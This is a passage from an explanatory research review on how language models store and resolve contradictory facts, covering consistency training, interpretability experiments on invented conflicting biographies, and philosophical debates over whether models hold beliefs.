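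Consistency improved in these experiments, but they can't show whether accuracy did, because the simulated players have no true heights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on real facts in English. Llama 2 7B wrote statements, generated others that they implied or contradicted, and estimated how likely each was to be true. A program then chose the most probable consistent set of true-or-false labels, and the model was trained on the result. Its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, but only to 77.5% without the consistency check. Training on the initial statements alone gave 80.0%, though that figure varied considerably between runs. The study doesn't show where the original errors came from.

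*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. It analyses methods that search for the set of answers a model finds most probable jointly, where each answer can affect the probability of the others. The accuracy guarantee is strongest when the original model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. If the training texts support a consistent falsehood, the most coherent set of answers may include it.

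### Evidence from natural language

Betz and Richardson leave open whether voting explains the contradictions of models trained on ordinary text, and whether their remedy would work on such models. Voting probably does not explain their opening example, in which a model called XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. For voting to produce this, most texts on the subject would have to put Paris north of Warsaw, although Paris is far to the south. A failure to recall the facts is more likely.

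Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran the closest later test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 US cities by population and every pair of 50 isotopes by half-life, along with two sets of value judgements. They varied the wording, the order of the two options and the labels.

If a model with a single ranking and independent random errors picks city i over j and city j over k, each at least half the time, it should pick i over k at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

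Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five internally consistent rankings. For populations, four of the seven language models needed about two to five rankings, and the others needed one or barely more. Using several rankings clearly improved predictions for unseen pairs of isotopes but made little or no difference for cities.

One would expect this pattern if a model switched between groups of authors, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on millions of authors produces it. But they didn't compare the rankings with any training texts, and their factual results suggest a different explanation. Denver is the 19th largest US city. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the fitted rankings placed it third among the 50 cities, and the most heavily weighted one placed it 41st. It's hard to imagine a group of authors who believe either, and Chawla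 and colleagues describe such cases as "structured confusion". The two Gemma models needed only one ranking for each factual task but still broke the rule, so a mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation. Correlated errors between comparisons could also produce these patterns.

None of this work traces a contradiction in a natural-language model to the majority positions in its training texts. If the training texts are published, a tester could find sets of three related claims for which the majority positions are inconsistent when taken together. The tester could then check whether the model contradicts itself more often on these sets than on similar sets with consistent majority positions.

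### A story that no witness told

DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a plain-language account of Betz and Richardson's experiments, describes a model's initial answers as based on "hearsay". The discursive dilemma makes them stranger than ordinary hearsay. Someone who passes on a rumour repeats what another person said, so in principle one can ask that person why she believed it. But if a model generates the claims that Cavalli studied medicine at Arden and that Arden never taught medicine, there is no one to ask, because none of the 100 authors believed both.

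Checking the claims one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. A reader who asked for sources would find 60 authors who put Cavalli at Arden, 70 who say he studied medicine and 70 who say Arden never taught medicine. Most authors would support each claim, but no single source would support all three.

Training the model on its own conclusions might remove the contradiction, for example by leading it to say that Arden did teach medicine. That answer would agree with 30 of the authors, but the model would have adopted it to be consistent with its other answers, not because those 30 had better evidence.

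## Where the competing facts are found inside the network

Pham and colleagues examined the internal workings of models trained on contradictory texts that the researchers had generated. They wanted to find out how one set of weights can produce both Arden and Belmar, which neither the training texts nor a model's answers show.

### A thousand people with two biographies

The dataset contains short, Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, it adds a second biography with either a different university and degree subject or a different employer. The universities and employers have random names, so they were very unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data. Niels Cavalli, for example, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. This report calls these universities Arden and Belmar.

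Pham and colleagues further trained four open models with about 1 billion to 4 billion weights (GPT2-XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B) on the 3,000 biographies. They also trained a clean twin of each model, starting from the same weights but using only the first biography of each person. The clean twin was trained on the biography that says Cavalli went to Arden, but not the one that says he went to Belmar. Differences between the twins should therefore come from the contradiction, though they could also come from the smaller number of texts used to train the clean twin. To check this, the researchers built a second clean dataset that assigned the removed facts to new people, and the results hardly changed.

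To test a model, the researchers gave it the opening that Cavalli's two biographies share, which ends "Their journey into academia led them to University of". They recorded the probabilities of the two possible continuations.

In GPT2-XL, the answer from the first biography was on average only 1.7 percentage points more probable than the conflicting answer. This roughly fits frequency matching, since the model read both versions equally often. For individual people, however, the two probabilities differed by an average of 27 points in one direction or the other, so frequency matching held only on average. If the two answers shared nearly all the probability, a typical split would be about 64% to 36%. The model seems to have usually kept both claims, because overwriting one would have produced gaps close to 100 points.

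Pham and colleagues did not investigate why a model favours one claim about a particular person. It may depend on something as arbitrary as which biography came last in training.

### Reading a prediction off each layer

A transformer processes text in a series of layers; GPT2-XL has 48. At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of separate units called heads (25 per layer in GPT2-XL), which bring in information from earlier positions, such as the one where Cavalli's name appears. The feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next word, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

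The logit lens, a tool that Pham and colleagues used, applies this last conversion early. If x is the residual stream partway through the network and W is the matrix, the lens computes

P = softmax(Wx),

which gives the probabilities the network would produce if it stopped there. Pham and colleagues applied it before and after each part of each layer, and defined a part's contribution to Arden as the resulting change in Arden's probability.

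In GPT2-XL, the confidence of both the conflicted model and its clean twin rises until about layer 40, where the conflicted model becomes uncertain. The other three models are broadly similar. The attention parts contribute more to the two competing answers than the feed-forward parts do, and most of their contribution comes in the later layers.

This suggests that the two claims compete late in the network, but the logit lens can be misleading. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models, including a small OPT model. In more than half of that model's layers, the lens's top prediction was often the word the model had last read. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens is informative in the final third of a network but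 often gives gibberish in the early layers. In GPT2-XL, the final third starts at about layer 33, so the split at layer 40 falls where the lens is most reliable. The twins' apparent agreement in the early layers is much weaker evidence, because the lens could fail to decode a conflict there.

Measuring contributions in probabilities also tends to make late layers look more important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that adding 2 to a word's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. An early layer could therefore raise Arden's score as much as a late one but appear to contribute far less.

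A late split could also come from uncertainty without any conflict. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens, a version of the tool that learns a separate correction for each layer. They compared multiple-choice questions that five models answered correctly with questions they got wrong, treating the wrong answers as more uncertain. The probability of the model's chosen answer jumped at about the same layers in both groups, but settled lower for the wrong answers. The twins in Pham and colleagues' study may therefore diverge late because one ends up less certain than the other. Comparing people who have conflicting facts with people who appear in no biography would help separate conflict from ignorance. The tuned lens would suit this comparison because Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on one model transfers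 well to fine-tuned versions of it.

### Replacing part of the network's state

The logit lens shows what information one can decode at a given layer, but as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, it doesn't show what the model uses. Activation patching tests what the model uses by replacing part of its internal state with the state from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that component's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

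To patch Cavalli's run towards Arden, Pham and colleagues needed a run in which the answer was clearly Arden. They first used the same model's run on another person, whose only biography named Arden. In GPT2-XL, patching changed the balance between the two answers most at layers 43 and 44. At layer 44, patching in the first answer widened its average lead from 1.7 points to 7.3, while patching in the second answer put that one ahead by 3.8 points. These shifts are small beside the typical gap of 27 points, so most answers would stay the same. In an earlier version of the paper, such patches switched GPT2-XL's answer in roughly 10% to 20% of university conflicts, and some lowered the probability of the answer they were meant to promote. One likely reason is that the borrowed state also carries information about the other person.

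Patching from the clean twin avoids this problem, because both models read the same text about Cavalli. The method comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). It works only if the two models represent information in compatible ways, which isn't guaranteed after separate training. Prakash and colleagues found good compatibility between Llama 7B and versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The original model could say which object was in which box 66% of the time. Copying in the outputs of certain heads from the fine-tuned models raised its accuracy to 82%, the same as theirs.

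Pham and colleagues tried this on their invented biographies and on real topics from DYNAMICQA. They also tried amplifying the output of selected attention heads so that it has a larger effect. The table shows how often each method switched the answer to the intended one, as a range across models.

| Intervention | Planted conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers copied from the clean twin | 21–67% | 14–43% |
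| Selected attention heads amplified | 84–99% | 48–78% |

The "real" conflicts concern real subjects, but Pham and colleagues introduced these through further training too, using altered facts as the rival claims. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on contradictions that a model learned in its original training, where one claim may appear in thousands of differently worded texts. The models in this study were trained repeatedly on a handful of fixed templates (40 passes through the data for GPT2-XL), so the rival claims may be unusually easy to separate.

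If patching from the clean twin switches the answer to Arden, that also doesn't show that the conflicted model had kept Arden, because the answer comes from the twin's training. The conflicted model's probabilities without patching are better evidence that it kept both claims.

### Amplifying a few dozen heads

Amplification is more informative about what the conflicted model retained, because it strengthens signals instead of replacing a whole layer. Intervening on relatively few heads is enough to switch answers. In an additional experiment, the switching rate rose steeply until the researchers had intervened on about 2% of heads in Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B, or 5% in GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 1B (about 20 to 60 heads, depending on the model), and then began to level off. Most of the heads with the largest contributions were in the final layers. Llama and OPT also had some in the first layer, but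 Pham and colleagues caution that the logit lens is less reliable there.

The high success rates are partly a result of the method. Researchers select heads that raise Belmar's score, so amplifying the output of those heads should raise it further. As with the yes-or-no questions, a third university that neither biography mentions, such as Dunmore, would be a useful control. If amplifying the strongest Dunmore heads produced "Dunmore" just as easily, the method would show only that amplifying selected heads can push the network towards any university.

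Amplifying the right heads is also difficult because a head's effect can depend on the input. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided heads into those that promote a model's memory and those that promote the text in its prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that some heads switch between these roles when the prompt changes. They identified the four heads in Gemma 2B that had the largest effect when the prompt contained one short false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph instead, two of the four had the opposite effect. Disabling more heads also didn't always help more. Disabling the three heads whose removal helped most raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 24%, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 14%.

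Their solution, called Just Run Twice, first selects heads that help in every type of conflict tested. It then runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, and again with scaled copies of those outputs added in. Because the outputs are recorded before any head is changed, changing one head can't distort what is recorded from a later one. These experiments concern conflicts between memory and context, but they give reason not to assign a head a permanent label such as "the Belmar head".

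### The search for a shared circuit

In interpretability research, a "circuit" is a set of components that together carry out a task. If models had a general circuit for settling conflicts, the same components should matter for Cavalli and for everyone else with two biographies. Pham and colleagues looked for such a circuit and found none.

This result, like the effects of amplification, is consistent with separate pathways carrying Arden and Belmar to the end of the network. Each pathway would add to the score of its own answer, and the model would give the answer with the higher total. No component would need to detect that the two claims conflict, which would help explain why a model can state one claim without any sign that it also stores the other.

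Failing to find a circuit is only modest evidence that there isn't one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that when either of two components is enough to do a job, disabling one may change nothing. In some networks, backup heads become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about which components are important could also depend on the methods used for patching and for scoring the result.

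Separate pathways also appear when facts don't conflict. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia 2.8B completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads respond mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Rome and Italy. Others respond mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third group of heads does both, and the feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries. Italy gets the highest score because these contributions add up, although most would be too weak alone. If several mechanisms support a single undisputed fact, finding several in Cavalli's case isn't enough to show that the network stores two claims in different places.

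### Storage and transport

Patching can switch an answer at a different place in the network from where the fact is stored. Suppose an early feed-forward layer retrieves "Arden" when it processes Cavalli's name, and an attention head at layer 44 moves this information to the end of the sentence. Patching layer 44 would then restore "Arden", because the patched state already contains the result of the earlier retrieval. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a patch as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer. Testing whether the component is necessary requires the reverse experiment, which replaces part of the clean run with a state from the conflicted run.

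Other research gives good reason to suspect an arrangement like this. Pham and colleagues concentrated on attention because its measured contributions were larger, and left the feed-forward layers largely unexamined. But *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews a long line of work suggesting that models store facts in the feed-forward layers, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these layers as the main site of factual recall. In the account that Chughtai and colleagues build on, early feed-forward layers retrieve many facts about a subject at once, before the model has processed the words that specify which fact is needed, and attention heads later extract the relevant ones.

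An effect in late layers can be mistaken for a second retrieval site. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports two peaks in the effect of restoring groups of layers in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early peak, at layers 0 to 8, marked where the model looked up the fact. The late peak, at layers 18 to 25, was the sum of many small, redundant contributions that passed the result along. Diffusion models work differently from the four models here, so the finding may not apply to them.

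Cavalli's two universities might therefore be stored in the same place and separate only when late attention heads read from it, or they might be stored separately from the start. Patching the early feed-forward layers at the position of Cavalli's name, in both directions between the twins, would help show which.

### The missing test of wording

The main experiments use one prompt per person, so they concern conflicts like Model A's. They don't establish whether the findings extend to Model B, whose answer depends on the wording.

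Pham and colleagues tried two other wordings in GPT2-XL. Both gave Cavalli's birth date and birthplace, then one continued with "studied at University of" and the other with "graduated from University of". Layers 43 and 44 again had the largest effects. These shorter wordings produced more one-sided answers. Before any patching, the average gap between the two answers, regardless of which was ahead, was about 36 points under both, compared with 27 under the original.

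However, these figures are averages over people, and the study doesn't report whether any individual's answer changed with the wording. The idea that different wordings activate different pathways is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe respond to different words in the prompt.

Their findings also suggest another way the wording could change the answer. The heads that respond to the type of fact requested make some answers more likely than others, almost regardless of the subject. If "graduated from" activates heads that make Belmar more likely, the phrase could move Belmar from narrowly behind Arden to narrowly ahead. The model would then have one almost evenly balanced memory of Cavalli, and the phrase would add a general bias.

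One could test this by finding people about whom the model gives different answers under two wordings, then copying the outputs of a few late heads from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those heads carry the effect of the wording. The next step would be to copy the same heads' outputs from a run about someone with no connection to either university. If the answer about Cavalli still changes, the phrase itself favours Belmar. If it changes only when the outputs come from Cavalli's own run, the wording has selected between two things the model learned about him.

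## Whether the model believes one of the two claims

The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a network can store both answers, Arden and Belmar, and that the two compete in its last layers. This doesn't settle whether the model believes either claim, because a library with two biographies of Cavalli also contains both claims and believes neither. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires beyond storing a claim, and their three main accounts lead to different conclusions about Models A and B.

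### Three accounts of belief

On the representational account, a belief is a stored inner state that functions as one. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method of listing the functions that distinguish beliefs from desires and intentions, then checking whether a candidate state performs them. The paper argues that tools for looking inside a network can't establish this on their own. If a model has a state that amounts to believing that Cavalli studied at Arden, that state should affect not only which university the model names, but also its answers about which city he lived in as a student and whether he could have met someone who taught at Arden. Pham and colleagues tested only how models complete sentences with the disputed name. Their results are good evidence of two stored associations, but they don't show whether either one has these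 wider effects.

On the dispositional account, believing something means having a certain pattern of dispositions, such as to say it when asked, rely on it in reasoning and be surprised if it turns out to be false. The internal mechanism doesn't matter as long as the pattern is there. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version in which belief depends entirely on actual and potential behaviour together with conscious experience. If behaviour is enough, language models may soon have beliefs or may have them already, but the question is harder if consciousness is also necessary. For a model whose answers change with the wording, the issue is whether its dispositions are steady enough to form a pattern.

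Model A's dispositions depend on the software that picks its words. The model looks like a firm believer in Arden if the software always picks the most likely word, but not if it draws words at random. It would be odd if a setting outside the network determined whether the model had the belief. A dispositionalist could reply that the believer is the whole system, including that software, or that answers to one question are too small a part of the pattern to show whether the model has the belief. Model B's dispositions are firm under each wording but conflict across wordings, and dispositionalism gives no reason to count some wordings more than others.

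According to the third account, interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this definition from two philosophers. Someone who is 60% confident in Arden and wants to be right should always answer Arden. Model A therefore behaves like a rational believer when the software picks the most likely word. When the software draws the word at random, we also have to assume that the model uses a lottery to choose which answer to report.

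Interpretationists also usually assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) traces this principle of charity to Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Model B answers Arden when the question is about studying, attending or being a student, and Belmar when it is about a degree or an alma mater. Read charitably, these answers might express a belief that Cavalli started at Arden and graduated from Belmar, which would be consistent but false, since he attended only one university. The tester can ask how many universities he attended. If the model says two, it may have one mistaken story. If it says one, the charitable reading fails, and no single consistent set of beliefs predicts all its answers.

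| Account | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state with the right role | A credence of 0.6 in Arden, if one state carries it and the model relies on it | Possibly two beliefs, each controlling some answers |
| Pattern of dispositions | Belief in Arden if the software picks the most likely word; unclear if it draws at random | No clear verdict |
| Best interpretation | A credence of 0.6, which fits less well if the software draws at random | One mistaken story about two universities, or no good interpretation |

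### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one to bet on. But a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about them. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in a network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. Such a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

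- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the tags are roughly consistent with one another and with the laws of probability, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tags works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
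- Use: the model relies on the tags when it produces text.

Model B's changing answers most obviously cast doubt on its coherence. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag, because they describe the same state of affairs. If equivalent sentences get very different tags, we can't understand the model as viewing the world in one way. The changing answers don't count against accuracy, because Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed questions from tests of accuracy and use settled facts. They don't count against uniformity either, because it concerns differences between subject areas.

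But coherence is a condition on the model's inner state, and the answers are only indirect evidence of that state. Suppose a tester could read the tag for "Cavalli studied at Arden" while Model B answers each of the five questions. If the tag changes with the answers, the state is incoherent. If the tag favours Arden every time, the state is coherent but didn't control the two Belmar answers, so the condition of use fails on those questions. We would expect a steady tag if the model believed the Arden claim and misspoke when it said Belmar. To make that explanation convincing, the tester would also have to show that the tag controls the model's answers to most other questions.

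Model A could meet all four conditions. A tag of 0.6 for Arden and 0.4 for Belmar under every wording is coherent, and when the software draws at random, the answers follow it exactly. Model A would then have a credence of 0.6 that Cavalli went to Arden, which isn't obviously the same as believing it. The tags for separate claims must also be consistent with each other. Davidson and colleagues' retrained models accepted both the old and the new answer to a question. A model that gave each university 0.8 when the tester asked about them separately would be incoherent, because the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true can't sum to more than 1.

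### Looking for truth inside the network

To read such tags, researchers train probes. A probe is a separate, usually simple program that receives part of a network's internal state, but not the text, and classifies the text as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe that scored well on their own datasets, but those datasets included sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Guessing would get about half right if true and false sentences were equally common. Burns and colleagues built another early detector, which searched for readings that were consistent with one another, without using known answers. It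 also failed on sentences with added negations.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain that, on a set of settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. For conflicting facts, the most important of these properties is probably how common a claim is. The true claim about a settled fact is usually also the most common one, so a probe trained on such facts could be tracking either truth or frequency. But Arden could be the more common claim and still be false, if most of its mentions copy a careless obituary. A probe that scored Arden higher might then show only that the network had encoded which claim was more common, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small models did.

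These failures discredit the detectors more than the idea that models have beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum post about the same tests, treats whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. Later probes have done better. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four conditions to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Shifting their internal state along the direction a probe had identified reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, which suggests uniformity, but coherence was only moderate.

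The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts. However, the weakest result was for coherence, the condition that matters most in Cavalli's case. Moderate coherence over a whole dataset could come from small errors throughout or from a minority of facts whose tags change completely with the wording. A direct test would apply the probes to facts like Cavalli's under several wordings and record the model's answers.

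Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested a different kind of stability. They gave 16 open models true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others used invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They first trained a probe to separate the true statements from all the rest. They then trained a second probe to group the statements with invented names with the true ones, and counted the true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected.

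Up to 32.7% of the accepted truths were lost in this way. In a second version, the researchers put 100 invented statements into the prompt before asking whether a real statement was true. The models then stopped accepting up to 36.3% of the truths they had accepted without the invented statements. Statements from fiction caused far fewer losses in both versions. Dies and colleagues suggest that models represent familiar fiction as distinct from fact but represent unfamiliar invented statements as close to fact.

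The first figure is weaker evidence of unstable belief than it looks. Both probes read the same internal states of the same model, so a lost truth shows that the boundary between true and invented statements is hard to draw, not that the model's belief changed. The second figure does show a change in the model's answers. Reading about Norminsk gives no reason to doubt where a real city is, so a firm belief should survive it. But both figures are maximums, and neither test involves rewording a question. Cavalli's case would need its own test, such as comparing how often unrelated statements change the model's answers about disputed and undisputed facts.

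### Whether models act on their probabilities

Beliefs should also guide action. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of events in 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They then showed each model a market price and asked it to bet part of $100. If a model's probability for an event is 35% and the market's is 25%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side its own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time in any condition, and many strong models, such as the GPT series, bet against their own probabilities more often than not.

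The models mostly understood the task. When the bet was on a fair coin priced at 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. The direction of each model's bets also correlated at roughly 0.85 to 0.90 between two versions of the task with different financial goals, so the models had fairly stable dispositions to bet. But their bets often disagreed with the probabilities they gave. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since a small random change in an estimate close to the market price is enough to switch the side a model bets on.

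Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept those answers. We would expect a model with beliefs to keep confident answers more often than uncertain ones. Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation between confidence and keeping an answer was 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, it was −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the model's answers, but 0.64 when they used repeated sampling. Whether a model appears to stand by its beliefs can therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence.

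Smolin and Wilder got a much more favourable result with newer models. They tested nine models on whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each of 500 cases per subject, they asked for 16 outputs: three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

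logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)), β is positive, and α and β are fitted separately for each type of decision. A higher degree of belief can therefore only make "yes" more likely.

If a model has no stable view of a case, its answers to some questions shouldn't help predict its answers to others. For the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from some answers predicted the rest well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Inferring two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the full set of answers.

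Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who only wants the best average result should use a threshold of one third in all three. Weaker models often required more confidence before betting, but such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which they show these thresholds.

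This difference in capability probably explains part of the contrast with the results of Pal and colleagues, whose strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies also measure different things. If a model always needs extra confidence before it bets, its bets would often not match its stated probabilities in the Metaculus test. Its bets could still rise and fall with those probabilities, so Smolin and Wilder's formula would predict them well. They suggest that such a model has degrees of belief but doesn't convert them consistently into numbers and decisions.

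Even fairly coherent models can give slightly inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of bets that are each fair by a model's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. For example, if a model gave Arden 0.7 and Belmar 0.5, $1.20 would be a fair price by its probabilities for two tickets that each pay $1 if the named university is right. At most one ticket can win, so the model would lose at least 20 cents if it bought both. The study put 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 stock-days. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 stock-days and at least 1% on only 6. It averaged about 0.2%, which was too large to be a rounding effect but far smaller than the loss in the Cavalli example.

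Smolin and Wilder's results make it much harder to argue that language models are too erratic to have beliefs, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model has a belief about Cavalli's university. In their tests, the prompt contains the facts of the case and the model judges what follows, whereas it has to recall Cavalli's university from memory. A model could also be highly predictable across 500 cases but still change its answer with the wording on a few disputed facts.

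Another of their experiments raises the question of whether the belief belongs to the weights or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model concludes Arden in one conversation and Belmar in another, each conversation may have a stable belief even though the weights don't favour either answer.

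### Defences of belief and a more cautious alternative

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts words. They argue that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track truth in some domains as a by-product. Tracking truth may likewise help a model predict text. Their argument shows only that belief is possible, and Cavalli is a hard case for it, because a model that predicts these texts as accurately as possible will name the wrong university at least 40% of the time.

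Goldstein and Levinstein give a more direct defence of ascribing beliefs to models, answering sceptics who argue, for instance, that a system trained only on text can't understand claims about the external world. But they concentrate on whether models represent the world. They are more tentative about whether models also have stable dispositions to act, and find the data on this "not decisive". Answers that change with the wording bear mainly on this second question.

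Model B's unstable answers seem to give sceptics a serious but inconclusive argument that the answers don't come from beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about arguments of this kind, which try to undercut apparent mental abilities by showing that they don't generalise as they should. People also give different answers when a question is framed differently, and Model B could be unstable about one man's university yet have steady beliefs about nearly everything else.

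Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by introducing "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is one, because most philosophers think belief takes more than interpretable behaviour. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment's shape.

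Congdon objects that the term isn't very useful if a single prompt, such as an instruction to play a villain, can reverse what it describes. This is a weaker problem for the term than Model B's change of answer, because a good interpreter takes the instruction into account, just as we know that an actor playing a villain says things she doesn't believe. "Where did Niels Cavalli take his degree?" contains no instruction to play a part, so role-play doesn't explain the change to Belmar.

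Calling the state a quasi-belief also doesn't settle which claim Model B quasi-believes, because the interpreter still has to choose between the two. On Chalmers's view, users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the weights. Two users who get different answers from Model B might then be talking to two quasi-agents, one that quasi-believes Arden and one that quasi-believes Belmar, and neither contradicts itself. The tester can check this by using both wordings in one conversation. If the model keeps its first answer, the result fits this proposal, but if it switches, the conflict is inside a single quasi-agent.

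### Whether the likelier answer is the belief

A simple rule is that the model believes whichever answer it gives the highest probability, which for Model A is Arden. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since a person who is 60% sure might well say, "I think he went to Arden." But under this rule, a model that gives Arden 51% would also count as believing that Cavalli went there. So would a model that gives Arden 40% and two other universities 30% each, even though it gives a 60% probability that he didn't go to Arden.

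Under this rule, a model can also believe contradictory claims when its probabilities are coherent. In the earlier example, most of the 100 authors said Cavalli studied at Arden, most said he studied medicine, and most said Arden never taught it. If a model gives each claim a probability equal to the share of authors who made it, and believes whatever is more likely than not, it believes all three.

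A higher threshold for belief can rule out contradictions. If k claims can't all be true, their coherent probabilities add up to at most k − 1, so they can't all be above (k − 1)/k. A threshold of two thirds therefore rules out contradictions among three claims, and with that threshold Model A no longer believes Arden. Longer lists of claims need higher thresholds, such as 99% for a hundred claims.

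A belief should also survive small changes in the evidence. Dies and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who treats such stability as part of rational belief. Suppose Model A reads a document that it would be twice as likely to see if Cavalli had gone to Belmar as if Cavalli had gone to Arden. Its odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Arden should become 3 to 4, which lowers the probability of Arden from 60% to 43%. The same document would lower a probability of 99% only to 98%. One weak piece of evidence can therefore reverse Model A's preference, so it is more accurate to say that Model A has a degree of belief in Arden than that it believes Cavalli went there.

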